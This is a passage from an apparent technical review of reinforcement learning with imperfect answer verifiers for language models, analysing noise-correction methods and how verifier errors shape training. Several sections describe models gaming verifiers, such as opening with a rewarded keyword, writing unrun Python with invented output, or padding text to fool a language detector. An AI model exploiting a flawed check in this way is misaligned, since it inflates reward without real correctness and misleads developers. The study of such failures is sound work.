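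Correction can also matter when there are more than two reward levels, because noise can then change which policy is best, as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the noise turns a 1 into a 0 with probability 0.6. Responses worth 1 then earn 0.4 on average and rank below those worth 0.5. With two levels, random noise can reverse the order only if J is negative.

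Wang and colleagues usually also had to estimate the error rates. They took the most common reward observed for each combination of state and action as the true one, then counted how often the other rewards appeared. This works in a game where the same situations recur, but not for a string-matching verifier, which gives a repeated response the same verdict every time, even when the verdict is wrong.

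### Two corrections for verifiers

Cai and colleagues brought both ideas to language models in October 2025 and later revised their paper. Their backward correction solves the equation E[R | R*] = a + J R* for the clean reward:

R̂ = (R − a) / J.

The corrected reward averages (a + J R* − a)/J = R*, the true reward. This corrected reward is Wang and colleagues' surrogate for rewards of 1 and 0.

The forward correction works on the weights of the score function. An accepted response gets weight b and a rejected one b − 1. A correct response is accepted with probability 1 − b, so its average weight is

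(1 − b) b + b (b − 1) = 0.

A wrong response is accepted with probability a, so its average weight is

a b + (1 − a)(b − 1) = a + b − 1 = −J.

On average, then, the update ignores correct responses and pushes wrong ones down. Because the score function averages to zero over all responses, pushing wrong responses down is the same as pushing correct ones up:

−J E[ (1 − R*) ∇log π ] = J E[ R* ∇log π ].

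Cai and colleagues conclude that their forward correction recovers the direction of the policy gradient under clean rewards and needs only the false-negative rate. Patrini's method of the same name applies the noise to a classifier's predicted probabilities. The two methods work in largely different ways, because a policy does not predict whether its output will pass or fail.

The table shows both corrections for a = 0.1 and b = 0.2.

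| | Weight if accepted | Weight if rejected | Average if correct | Average if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Backward | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.7 |

Only the difference between the last two columns affects the expected gradient. It is 0.7 for the observed reward, 1 for the backward correction and 0.7 for the forward correction. The backward correction shifts and rescales the observed reward, so it multiplies the expected gradient of plain REINFORCE by 1/J. The forward weights are b and b − 1, which are the observed rewards 1 and 0 minus the constant 1 − b. Subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, so the forward correction has the same expected gradient as no correction. This holds for any value of b. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix but argue that the constant still matters for finite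 batches with clipping and a KL penalty.

Neither correction adds information about which responses are correct. With these error rates and 20% accuracy, the observed reward has a variance of 0.182. Dividing the reward by J = 0.7 raises the variance to 0.372, compared with 0.160 for clean rewards. On average, the corrected gradient has the same length as the gradient from clean rewards, but estimating it equally reliably takes 2.3 times as many responses, with or without the correction.

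The forward correction can be noisier still. Its average weight over all responses is −J(1 − p), where p is the policy's accuracy, so on hard prompts it lowers the probability of most of the policy's responses. If gradient noise grows with the average squared weight, the forward correction is about 2.7 times as noisy as subtracting the group mean at 20% accuracy, and about as noisy at 90%. This comparison qualifies the claim by Cai and colleagues that the forward correction has lower variance because it avoids dividing by J, since dividing by a constant increases the gradient and its noise by the same factor.

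### What group normalisation erases

The backward correction only shifts the rewards and rescales them by a positive factor, and GRPO's group normalisation undoes both. In a group of eight with two accepted responses, the corrected rewards are 1.29 for accepted responses and −0.14 for rejected ones, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Normalising them gives weights of 1.73 and −0.58, the same as GRPO computes from the uncorrected verdicts. Normalisation removes the effect of the forward weights in the same way.

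The revised paper describes this problem and avoids it by changing the training method. Backward-corrected runs use a leave-one-out baseline and a fixed scale in place of the group's standard deviation. Forward-corrected runs use only the constant 1 − b as a baseline. The table shows the weights for the same group of eight, omitting any fixed scale.

| Method | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
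| Uncorrected, with GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Backward, as implemented | 1.22 | −0.41 |
| Forward, as implemented | 0.20 | −0.80 |

A comparison between corrected and uncorrected runs therefore changes two things at once, the correction and the normalisation.

### The reported gains

Cai and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They used eight responses per problem, AdamW, a KL weight of 0.001 and one pass through the data. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that, with random errors at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, both corrections beat the uncorrected runs and came close to training with clean rewards.

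Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same noise and no correction lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.7% to 50.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With either correction, both scores stayed within 0.6 points of their values before training.

They also tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. To estimate b during training, they sent a random 10% of rejected responses to TinyV, a small language-model verifier, and scaled up the number it overturned. If the checker accepts 300 responses and TinyV overturns 10 from its 10% sample, the checker rejected about 100 correct responses in all, so b is about 100/400 = 0.25. This assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV is always right. The table gives average accuracy over the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's decisions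 changed the rewards but the gradient was not corrected.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

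Forward correction with appeals scored highest for every model, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the checker alone. Appeals alone scored lower than the checker alone for three of the four models, which suggests that TinyV wrongly overturned a fair number of rejections. If so, the estimate of b was also too high. The paper describes the corrected runs inconsistently: in one place TinyV's verdicts restore rewards, and in another they are used only to estimate b.

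An appendix gives the counts behind the MATH-500 error rates that Gupta and Joshi quote. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers (10.4%), while a language-model verifier wrongly rejected 81 (16.2%) and wrongly accepted 168 (33.6%). These published percentages are shares of all 500 problems, not of the correct or wrong answers alone, so a and b must be higher, and J must be lower than 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the language model. If half of the answers were correct, J would be 0.79 for the checker and almost zero for the language model. A J that low would help explain why training on a language-model judge did so poorly.

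In an experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Cai and colleagues made the false-negative rate depend on the response's format. The rate was 0.05 for standard formats and 0.45 for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. The false-positive rate was 0.2 for all responses. A hash of the response and the answer key determined whether each verdict was flipped, so an identical response to the same problem always received the same verdict.

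| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 39.7 |
| Uncorrected | 17.6 | 35.4 |
| Backward correction | 31.2 | 43.0 |
| Forward correction | 31.9 | 43.6 |

### What could produce the gains

The corrections leave the verifier's bias towards standard formats in place, so removing that bias cannot be the reason. Suppose the backward correction uses b = 0.25, midway between the two rates, so that J = 0.55. Correct answers in a standard format pass 95% of the time and earn an average corrected reward of 1.36, while those in a risky format pass 55% of the time and earn 0.64. Relative to the overall scale of the rewards, training still favours the standard format as much as before. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that covariance remains between the errors and the score function, and describe their formulas as correcting only the average rates.

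The main result to explain is why uncorrected training failed. The uncorrected run ended 2.7 points below the untrained model, even though the expected gradient should have raised accuracy, since correct answers passed 55% or 95% of the time and wrong ones only 20%. The corrected runs ended at 31.2% and 31.9%, about where the same model ended with the ordinary rule-based checker (31.6%).

Group normalisation is one possible cause, since both corrected runs drop it. With a = 0.2, a group of eight wrong answers gets mixed verdicts 83% of the time, and each mixed group produces a random update. If the verifier accepts just one of the eight, GRPO gives that response a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 for an accepted response in an evenly split group. A leave-one-out baseline gives weights of 1 and 0.57 in the same two cases, so it exaggerates the lone false positive less. But the difference is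 moderate, and El Mansouri and colleagues saw large losses in uncorrected runs that did not divide by the standard deviation.

The forward correction also differs from GRPO when the verifier rejects every response in a group. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, whereas the forward weights make all eight responses less likely. This could help a policy stop producing bad responses sooner. It cannot be the main cause of the gain here, because the leave-one-out baseline also gives a rejected group zero weight, and the backward correction gained almost as much.

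Instability is consistent with several of the results. The collapse on ARC-Challenge looks like damage from large random updates rather than slow learning. The smaller weights in the corrected runs also make the KL penalty relatively stronger, though this effect is probably small because the KL weight is only 0.001. The format experiment's scores are reported without any measure of variation between runs, so one bad uncorrected run could account for much of the gap.

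Cai and colleagues cite changes in the gradient's size and in the spread of the advantages as evidence that the corrections are active during training, but any change of normalisation would alter the same quantities. A more informative control, which the reported comparisons do not include, would use uncorrected 0/1 rewards with a leave-one-out baseline and no division by the standard deviation. The backward-corrected run differs from that control only by the constant factor 1/J, which AdamW mostly cancels. If the two runs matched, knowing the error rates would have contributed nothing.

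Their test with deliberately wrong error rates supports the same conclusion. The assumed rates were off by up to 0.1 from the true values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The forward correction's results barely changed, as expected when only a constant baseline changes. The backward correction did worse when the assumed rates were too high. With a leave-one-out baseline, the assumed a drops out of the numerator, so these errors only change the assumed J from 0.7 to between 0.6 and 0.8. That rescales the weights by at most 17%, and AdamW would cancel most of the rescaling. Run-to-run variation may explain part of the backward correction's decline.

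Knowing the rates would help more in cases that a single constant does not cover. If J is 0.9 on some prompts and 0.5 on others, dividing each prompt's centred rewards by its own J restores their relative weights. If J is negative, dividing by it corrects the gradient's direction, though the theorems of Cai and colleagues exclude that case. If b depends on the format, dividing R − a by 1 − a − b, using the b for each response's format, gives every correct answer an average reward of 1. That would remove the preference for standard formats, but it requires software that recognises each format and a reliable estimate of how often the verifier rejects correct answers in it, and someone who has both could probably repair the verifier instead.

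## Correct answers rejected because of their format or language

A checker that cannot parse decimals rejects every correct decimal and accepts every correct fraction. Unlike random rejections, these are avoidable, because the policy can learn to write fractions. False negatives of this kind usually slow training and change the style of the answers. The final policy can still be as accurate as one trained on clean rewards, but only if the policy sometimes writes correct answers in a form the checker accepts during training.

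### What the error adds to the gradient

Under random errors, all correct responses have the same acceptance probability, and so do all wrong ones. In general the probability also varies within each class:

m(x,y) = a + J R* + δ(x,y).

Here a, b and J are averages under the current policy. The remainder δ(x,y) is the gap between the acceptance probability of response y and the average for responses of the same correctness. It therefore averages to zero among correct responses and among wrong ones. Substituting this into the policy gradient gives

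E[ m ∇log π ] = a E[ ∇log π ] + J E[ R* ∇log π ] + E[ δ ∇log π ].

The first term is zero because the score function averages to zero. For the same reason, the last term is a covariance, so

∇V = J ∇V* + Cov( δ, ∇log π ).

The first part of the gradient is the clean gradient, scaled as it would be under random errors. The second part moves the policy towards responses that the verifier passes more often than other equally correct responses. An error can therefore change the direction of training only if the policy can make that error more or less likely by changing what it writes.

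A proof in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) applies this to a linear softmax policy, which gives each response y a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(y)), where φ(y) is a list of the response's features and θ holds one adjustable weight per feature. The score function is then φ(y) minus the policy's average φ, so the steering term is the covariance between δ and the features. If one feature records whether the answer is a decimal, a checker that rejects decimals lowers the weight on that feature. Errors uncorrelated with every feature don't change the weights on average.

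The whole policy gradient is also the covariance between the reward and the score function. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that, in this form, a constant reward still contributes nothing to the gradient when training clips or truncates the ratio between new and old probabilities.

In an appendix, Cai and colleagues derive a similar remainder for the weights of their forward correction. Those weights are the verdicts minus a constant, so averaging their covariance over correct and wrong responses gives exactly Cov(δ, ∇log π). Cai and colleagues use the covariance as a warning sign. If superficial cues predict the verdicts and also affect what the model writes, they advise making the verifier more robust or modelling its reliability for each response.

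### Rejecting the rare style or the common one

Two versions of the four-type example show how much it matters which style the verifier rejects. In the first, the verifier rejects every correct response with the feature and accepts every correct plain one. Since 10% of correct responses have the feature, b starts at 0.1 and J at 0.9. In the second, the verifier rejects every correct plain response, so b starts at 0.9 and J at 0.1. Both verifiers reject every wrong response. The table splits each type's initial gradient into its two parts.

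| Type | Feature rejected: J × clean | Feature rejected: steering | Plain rejected: J × clean | Plain rejected: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.1296 | +0.0180 | 0.0144 | −0.0180 |
| Correct, with the feature | 0.0144 | −0.0180 | 0.0016 | +0.0180 |
| Wrong, plain | −0.1296 | 0 | −0.0144 | 0 |
| Wrong, with the feature | −0.0144 | 0 | −0.0016 | 0 |

In the second version, the steering term outweighs the clean part for correct plain responses, so they become rarer from the first step even though J is positive.

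The two steering terms cancel when added over all correct responses, so at that moment they have no effect on accuracy. Under the growth rule, accuracy p changes at the rate

dp/dt = J p(1 − p),

the same as under random errors with the same current J. But steering makes the accepted style more common among correct answers, which lowers b and raises J. For a verifier that always accepts one style and always rejects the other, b falls at the rate b(1 − b).

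| Training time | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, feature rejected | Feature share | Accuracy, plain rejected | Feature share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.39 | 50% | 48% | 6.5% | 25% | 15% |
| 3.43 | 89% | 88% | 1.6% | 50% | 44% |
| 5 | 97% | 97% | 0.4% | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.98% | under 0.01% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

When the verifier rejects answers with the feature, the policy stops producing it and reaches 50% accuracy at t = 1.47, barely later than with clean rewards. When the verifier rejects answers without the feature, only the 2% of responses that are correct and have the feature receive a reward. Accuracy does not reach 50% until t = 3.43, and the feature spreads to nearly every response.

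Both runs approach full accuracy, because a policy can earn the maximum observed reward only by always giving correct answers that the verifier accepts. The observed reward also approaches 100% in both runs, whereas under random rejections it levels off at 1 − b.

The response-dependent error does less harm than a random error with the same starting rate. If the verifier rejected 90% of correct answers at random, J would stay at 0.1 and accuracy would not reach 50% until t = 13.9. The response-dependent error also starts with J = 0.1, but b falls to 50% by t = 2.2 and to 6% by t = 5.

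This advantage depends heavily on the growth rule, which lets a rare type grow at full speed. With ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, the run that rejects plain answers reaches 50% accuracy at about t = 35, compared with 4.0 for clean rewards and 40 for random rejections at b = 0.9. Sampling adds another delay because, at a pass rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight contain no accepted response, compared with 17% under clean rewards. A KL penalty also discourages large changes of style. At a weight of 0.5, the best policy under this verifier is 29% accurate, compared with 65% under clean rewards.

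### When accuracy suffers

If the verifier rejects every correct response to a prompt, changing the style of a correct response won't get it accepted. If the verifier also rejects every wrong response, all responses earn zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. If it instead accepts wrong responses at random at rate a, then J = −a, and training lowers accuracy on that prompt.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* similarly argues that if a verifier rejects every answer in one domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. The policy may still improve there by learning from other domains, since all prompts share the model's parameters, but the verdicts on the rejected domain contribute nothing to that improvement.

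The policy must also produce an accepted form at least occasionally, a limit that Rad and colleagues call a support barrier. In practice, nearly the same barrier applies to very rare forms. A run of 500 steps with 256 responses per step contains 128,000 responses, so a form that appears once in a million responses would probably never occur.

A third problem arises when the model is less accurate in the accepted form. The four-type example cannot show this, because its policy can increase any type independently. Suppose a model solves 90% of problems when it reasons in English and 60% when it reasons in Chinese, and the verifier rejects half of the correct English answers. English then earns 0.45 on average and Chinese earns 0.60, so training favours Chinese and accuracy falls from 90% towards 60%. English would earn more only if the verifier rejected less than a third of the correct English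 answers. False negatives alone are enough here to give the less accurate policy the higher reward.

Further training might raise accuracy in Chinese and remove the loss if the gap comes from a lack of practice rather than a lasting limit of the model.

### A formatting code as the trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tests response-dependent false negatives on the decimal sums described earlier. Whether a correct answer is rejected depends on whether it contains `\[`, the code that opens a displayed equation in the typesetting language LaTeX. The researchers chose this code because it was the most common formatting pattern when they trained with a clean verifier. One faulty verifier rejects correct answers that contain the code, and another rejects correct answers that lack it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses after training, alongside the earlier result for random rejections.

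| Model | Clean rewards | Random, b = 0.5 | Rejected if code present | Rejected if code absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 85.6 | 84.1 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| OLMo3-7B | 93.5 | 80.0 | 93.0 | 84.6 |

Penalising the code lowered each model's score by at most half a point, even though clean training encourages models to use it. Egashira and colleagues report that the models first unlearn the rejected format, which delays their improvement, and then improve much as they would under a clean verifier. They report the same delay with two other training algorithms, with an instruction-tuned Qwen model and with OLMo3-32B.

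Requiring the code made little difference to Qwen but left OLMo 8.9 points below its clean run. Given 16 attempts per problem, OLMo solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 96.2% after clean training. This result does not fit well with the paper's general description of these errors, which is that they delay learning but lead to similar final performance.

One explanation is that OLMo rarely used the code before training, so few of its correct answers earned a reward at first. A pattern that is common after clean training could still be rare at the beginning. The rule requiring the code also leaves fewer options than the rule against it, because a model can avoid the code by using any other format. If OLMo did start with few accepted answers, 500 steps may not have been enough to catch up. The result could also come from variation between runs. Measuring how often the code appears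 in the untrained model's correct answers, and training for longer, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Rejecting answers in English

The paper's most extreme verifier rejects every correct answer that the software library langdetect classifies as English. Both models initially answer almost entirely in English, so the false-negative rate starts near 1 and J near 0. Random errors at the same average rates would give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

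At first, the training signal comes from the few correct responses that are not labeled English. If 1% of responses are not labeled English and 20% of those are correct, a batch size of 256 yields about one accepted response every two steps. The updates reinforce both correctness and whatever keeps a response from being labeled English. As fewer responses are labeled English, the false-negative rate falls and more correct answers earn a reward.

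The false-negative rate fell quickly in the experiments, and accuracy then rose as in the other delayed runs. The delay was longer than with the formatting code because the models had to switch languages before they could improve much at arithmetic.

Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words into its responses, which stopped langdetect from classifying them as English. This probably happened because such software classifies text by the frequency of short letter sequences, which repeating a few words distorts. The verifier therefore depended on langdetect's output, which only partly matched the language a human reader would see. A developer who used this verifier to teach OLMo another language would have seen the reward rise without getting the intended behaviour.

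This change of style does little harm in arithmetic, since the sums are the same in Chinese and the final answer is a number. In a task that depends on fluent writing, repeated words would make the response worse even if its final answer stayed correct. If R* measures only the final answer, such a response is still correct, and the algebra describes a harmless change of style. If R* also measures readability, the response is wrong, and the verifier produces a false positive by accepting it.

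### Rejections by ordinary checkers

Rule-based checkers reject many correct answers because of their style. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting or notation. Rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions.

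A policy can learn to avoid some of these rejections. In one study in the survey, models learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box to satisfy Math-Verify, a widely used checker. The policy can learn this rule from any prompt and apply it to all the others. It has no such rule to learn when the rejection depends on the answer key's wording, as when the key to a science question is "pressure falls" and the checker rejects "the pressure decreases". The policy can't tell from the question which wording the key uses, so learning the successful wording for one question helps little with the next.

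An average rejection rate does not distinguish these cases. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) therefore reports rejections by category of answer. It tests checkers on answers guaranteed to be equivalent to the reference, so every rejection is a false negative, and no human or model has to confirm it. It counts crashes separately from rejections.

Suppose an audit finds that a checker rejects 6% of correct answers. If the rejections are random, J is 0.94 on every prompt and training is slightly slower. If the checker rejects only decimals that could have been written as fractions, the policy learns to write fractions. If it rejects every correct answer to one kind of question, whatever the format, the policy learns nothing from those questions, however long it trains. The average rejection rate is the same in all three cases, but an audit by category can identify the last problem.

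Gupta and Joshi also report that checker failures are correlated within groups of eight responses, with an intraclass correlation of 0.53. A value of 0 means that failures within a group are unrelated, and 1 means that the responses in each group all pass or all fail. Shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation. When the checker rejects every correct answer in a group, there is no accepted correct answer to compare them with, so the policy can't learn from that group which style the checker accepts.

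That may be why natural rejections can cause a lasting drop in performance. In a training study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, false negatives from a rule-based checker slowed early learning and lowered the final score to 51.82, compared with 54.46 when a second verifier corrected them. The gap could also come from limited training, as with random errors.

### Fixed errors that look random

Some errors that are fixed for each response affect training almost as random errors would. The format experiment by Cai and colleagues used a hash to decide which verdicts to flip. A hash turns a text into a number with no visible relation to its meaning, so changing one comma can reverse the verdict.

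Suppose a hash rejects 40% of correct responses, and the policy can write N equally likely correct responses in a given style. The share rejected in that style typically differs from 40% by about √(0.4 × 0.6/N), which is 15 percentage points when N is 10 and half a point when N is 10,000. Styles with many possible responses therefore all lose almost the same share of their reward. The remainder δ is large for individual responses but almost uncorrelated with anything that distinguishes one style from another.

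If a policy could adjust the probability of every complete response separately, it would learn to avoid rejections even when a hash of the response determines them. Accepted responses would become more likely and rejected ones less likely, so b, the share of correct responses rejected, would fall just as it does when the verifier rejects a style. But a language model can rarely change the probability of one response without affecting others with similar wording or reasoning, and the verifier accepts some of those and rejects others. The conflicting updates average out, leaving roughly the clean gradient multiplied by 1 − b.

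This averaging is weaker when the model has few distinct responses to choose from. If it answers with a single number and no reasoning, the prompt may have only one correct response, which the hash either always accepts or always rejects. Ordinary checkers are closer to this case than the hash experiment was, because a checker that compares only the final answer treats every solution ending in "0.5" alike. Its errors therefore affect a few recurring strings that the policy can learn to avoid.

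Repeated prompts give the policy another chance to learn fixed errors. If each token has a typical probability of 0.9, a 300-token response has about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of appearing again word for word. At 0.999 per token, the chance is about 74%. A nearly deterministic policy that sees the same prompt many times could therefore have the same correct response rejected repeatedly and learn to avoid it. It could also learn that a certain wording passes on one prompt, even if that wording doesn't help on others.

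The experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* do not test whether a policy learns fixed errors, because no problem comes up twice, and Cai and colleagues made only one pass through their data. A direct test would train one policy for many passes with reward flips fixed by a hash, and another with flips redrawn at the same rates each time. If the policy learns the fixed errors, the false-negative rate should fall in the first run and stay constant in the second.

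## Wrong answers accepted because of a feature the model can produce

When a verifier accepts wrong answers written in a particular style, the policy learns to use that style and the errors become more common. These false positives can hold accuracy far below the level it would reach with correct rewards, or drive it to zero, even if they are rare at first. Errors become rarer when the verifier instead rejects correct answers in one style, because the policy stops using it.

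### The same 10%, at random and by trigger

In the four-type example, suppose the verifier accepts every correct response and every wrong response with the feature, and rejects all other wrong responses. The feature is then the trigger, and a tenth of wrong responses contain it, so a = 0.1, b = 0 and J = 0.9. A verifier that accepts a random 10% of wrong responses has the same values. The table gives each type's initial gradient component under the two verifiers.

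| Type | Start | Random errors | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.18 | +0.1296 | +0.1296 |
| Correct, with the feature | 0.02 | +0.0144 | +0.0144 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.72 | −0.1296 | −0.2016 |
| Wrong, with the feature | 0.08 | −0.0144 | +0.0576 |

Accuracy starts to rise at the same speed in both runs, so the first few updates look equally good. The runs differ only in their wrong responses, where the covariance term from the previous section makes triggered answers more common instead of slightly less common.

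| Training time | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, trigger | False-positive rate, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 1.39 | 47% | 43% | 31% |
| 3 | 79% | 63% | 69% |
| 5 | 96% | 70% | 94% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 71% | nearly 100% |

Training ends at 100% accuracy with random errors but only 71% with the trigger. In the trigger case, both types of correct response and the triggered wrong responses always pass, so all three grow by the same factor and keep their starting proportions. Together they began as 0.28 of all responses, and correct responses made up 0.20 of that 0.28, or 71%. Once the plain wrong responses are gone, every response earns a reward of 1, so the gradient vanishes and the reward curve shows a perfect score.

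### Adding random rejections

If the same verifier also rejects a random 20% of correct answers, then b = 0.2 and J = 0.7. Correct answers now pass with probability 0.8, but wrong answers with the trigger still always pass. The second column repeats the earlier case where both kinds of error are random.

| Training time | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, trigger | Observed reward, trigger | a, trigger | J, trigger |
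|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 24% | 10% | 0.70 |
| 1.39 | 40% | 37% | 49% | 31% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 67% | 49% | 74% | 69% | 0.11 |
| 3.58 | 75% | 49% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 5 | 89% | 46% | 88% | 94% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 25% | 95% | nearly 100% | −0.20 |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 4% | 99% | nearly 100% | −0.20 |

Accuracy rises at first because plain wrong responses, which start at 72% of the total, are disappearing. Correct responses grow as exp(0.8t) and triggered ones as exp(t), so the ratio of triggered to correct responses is 0.4 exp(0.2t), which keeps rising. Accuracy peaks at 49.4% at t = 3.58 and then falls towards zero, while the observed reward rises throughout.

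The random rejections alone would only have slowed training, and the trigger alone would have left accuracy at 71%. Together they reduce accuracy to zero, because the rejections lower the average reward for a correct answer below that for using the trigger.

This outcome depends on whether the trigger overrides the verifier's other checks. If it does, correct responses containing the trigger also always pass. Correct and wrong triggered responses then tie for the highest reward and keep their starting ratio of 0.02 to 0.08, so accuracy ends at 20%, where it began.

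With an ordinary gradient on the logits, accuracy reaches a higher peak, about 68% near t = 15, before declining. This gradient favours response types that are already common, and correct plain responses start out more than twice as common as triggered ones.

### When the best policy changes

Let τ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response containing the trigger. If the policy can learn to answer a prompt correctly every time, and random rejection is the only false negative, three cases are possible:

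- If τ < 1 − b, always answering correctly earns the most.
- If τ = 1 − b, correct answers and triggered wrong ones tie.
- If τ > 1 − b, the best policy always produces the trigger and is always wrong.

With no false negatives, correct answers always earn 1, the highest possible reward, so wrong answers containing a trigger can at most tie with them. Correct answers stop being optimal only when wrong answers with the trigger pass more often than correct answers do. Rejections the policy can avoid are less dangerous here than random ones, because the policy can switch to an accepted style and earn 1 again, which restores the tie.

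These conditions assume that the policy can solve the prompt. If the model succeeds with probability s when it tries, and the verifier rejects all untriggered wrong answers, trying earns an average reward of s(1 − b). When the model can't both try and use the trigger, the trigger earns more whenever τ > s(1 − b), which can happen even if b = 0. For example, a model that can solve 60% of problems earns less by attempting them than by using a trigger that passes 90% of the time. If the trigger is only a phrase that can be added to a real attempt, the model can do both, and its accuracy need not fall.

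A KL penalty of weight β changes the optimum from a single best type to a mixture. At that optimum,

odds of correct against triggered wrong = reference odds × exp((1 − b − τ)/β).

When the two pass equally often, the exponent is zero and the odds stay at their reference value for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) calls this a filter, because training changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not their proportions. In the example with the trigger alone, accuracy at the optimum is 53% for β = 0.5 and 71% for β = 0.1.

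With the random rejections added, the exponent is −0.2/β, and weakening the penalty first raises accuracy and then lowers it. Accuracy at the optimum rises from 43% at β = 0.5 to 49% at β = 0.28, then falls to 25% at β = 0.1 and nearly zero at β = 0.01. By contrast, under random errors with positive J, weakening the penalty always raised accuracy.

### Two keywords and two very different results

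*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* includes the clearest training experiments on such errors, on the same decimal sums as before. In the keyword runs, the verifier accepts any response that contains a chosen word, even if the answer is wrong. In the tolerance runs, it accepts any answer whose relative error (the distance from the true value divided by the true value) is below a threshold. The table shows the percentage of correct responses after training.

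| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Clean rewards | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Accepts "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Accepts relative error below 0.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts relative error below 1 | 66.9 | 50.8 |

When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and then did the arithmetic much as before. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output. The verifier treated the two words identically, but only "python" replaced the normal attempt at the problem. Egashira and colleagues call the first result a plateau and the second a collapse. Both patterns recurred with three random seeds and with OLMo3-32B.

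Part of the improvement in the "Certainly" run may have little to do with learning arithmetic. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model produce its most likely words more often, raises untrained Qwen from 20.6% to 53.3%, an increase equal to three quarters of the gain from training with the "Certainly" verifier. With 16 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it could still find most of the answers but did so less reliably. The gap was larger for OLMo, which solved 82.6% compared with 96.2% after clean training.

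Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero and the run resembled a clean one. The support barrier described in the previous section helped the developer here. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the same model levelled off much lower than the base model had. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it already gave many correct answers without the word, so rewarding the word did little to encourage correctness.

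Some features that trigger a false pass are hard for the model to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain range of lengths, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 0.3, and the errors only delayed training. Ranges near 300 did more damage, and training with correct rewards also brings the average response to about that length.

### Near misses and one-sided errors

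Accepting near misses can harm training even though approximate and exact arithmetic call for similar work. In the base models, accuracy plateaued but did not collapse. The false-positive rate approached 1 by about step 50, after which almost every response passed and the reward barely favored exact answers. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.0001.

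Egashira and colleagues then accepted only the half of the interval above the true answer, or only the half below it. This verifier makes strictly fewer errors at the start, but training ended worse than with the full interval, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided interval pushes the model towards over- or underestimation.

Suppose a model's answers scatter around some value with a standard deviation of 3% of the true answer. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% of the true answer, above or below, answers centered on the truth pass 99.9% of the time, and no other center does better. If it accepts only answers from the truth up to 10% above it, answers centered on the truth pass 50% of the time, while answers centered 5% too high pass 90% of the time. An exact answer would still get full reward, but a model that cannot yet be exact gets more reward when its answers are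 centered too high, so training moves it away from the accuracy it needs.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested unreliable triggers, where the verifier accepted a wrong response containing a trigger word only 80% or 50% of the time. At 80%, "python" delayed training substantially but no longer caused a full collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and training was close to clean.

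The condition τ < 1 − b explains the direction of these results. With no false negatives (b = 0), correct answers remain the best choice for any τ below 1, although a trigger that nearly always works disappears slowly. The four-type example gives the following accuracies.

| Trigger works | t = 5 | t = 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 80% of the time | 85% | 95% | 100% |
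| Always | 70% | 71% | 71% |

When a trigger word is unreliable, training also continues to favour correct answers after the word has spread. If the word works 80% of the time, wrong answers containing it pass 80% of the time and right ones always pass, so right answers earn 0.2 more on average. If it always worked, both would earn the same and training would not favour the right ones. The 0.2 difference could explain how Qwen recovered from a policy that had started to collapse.

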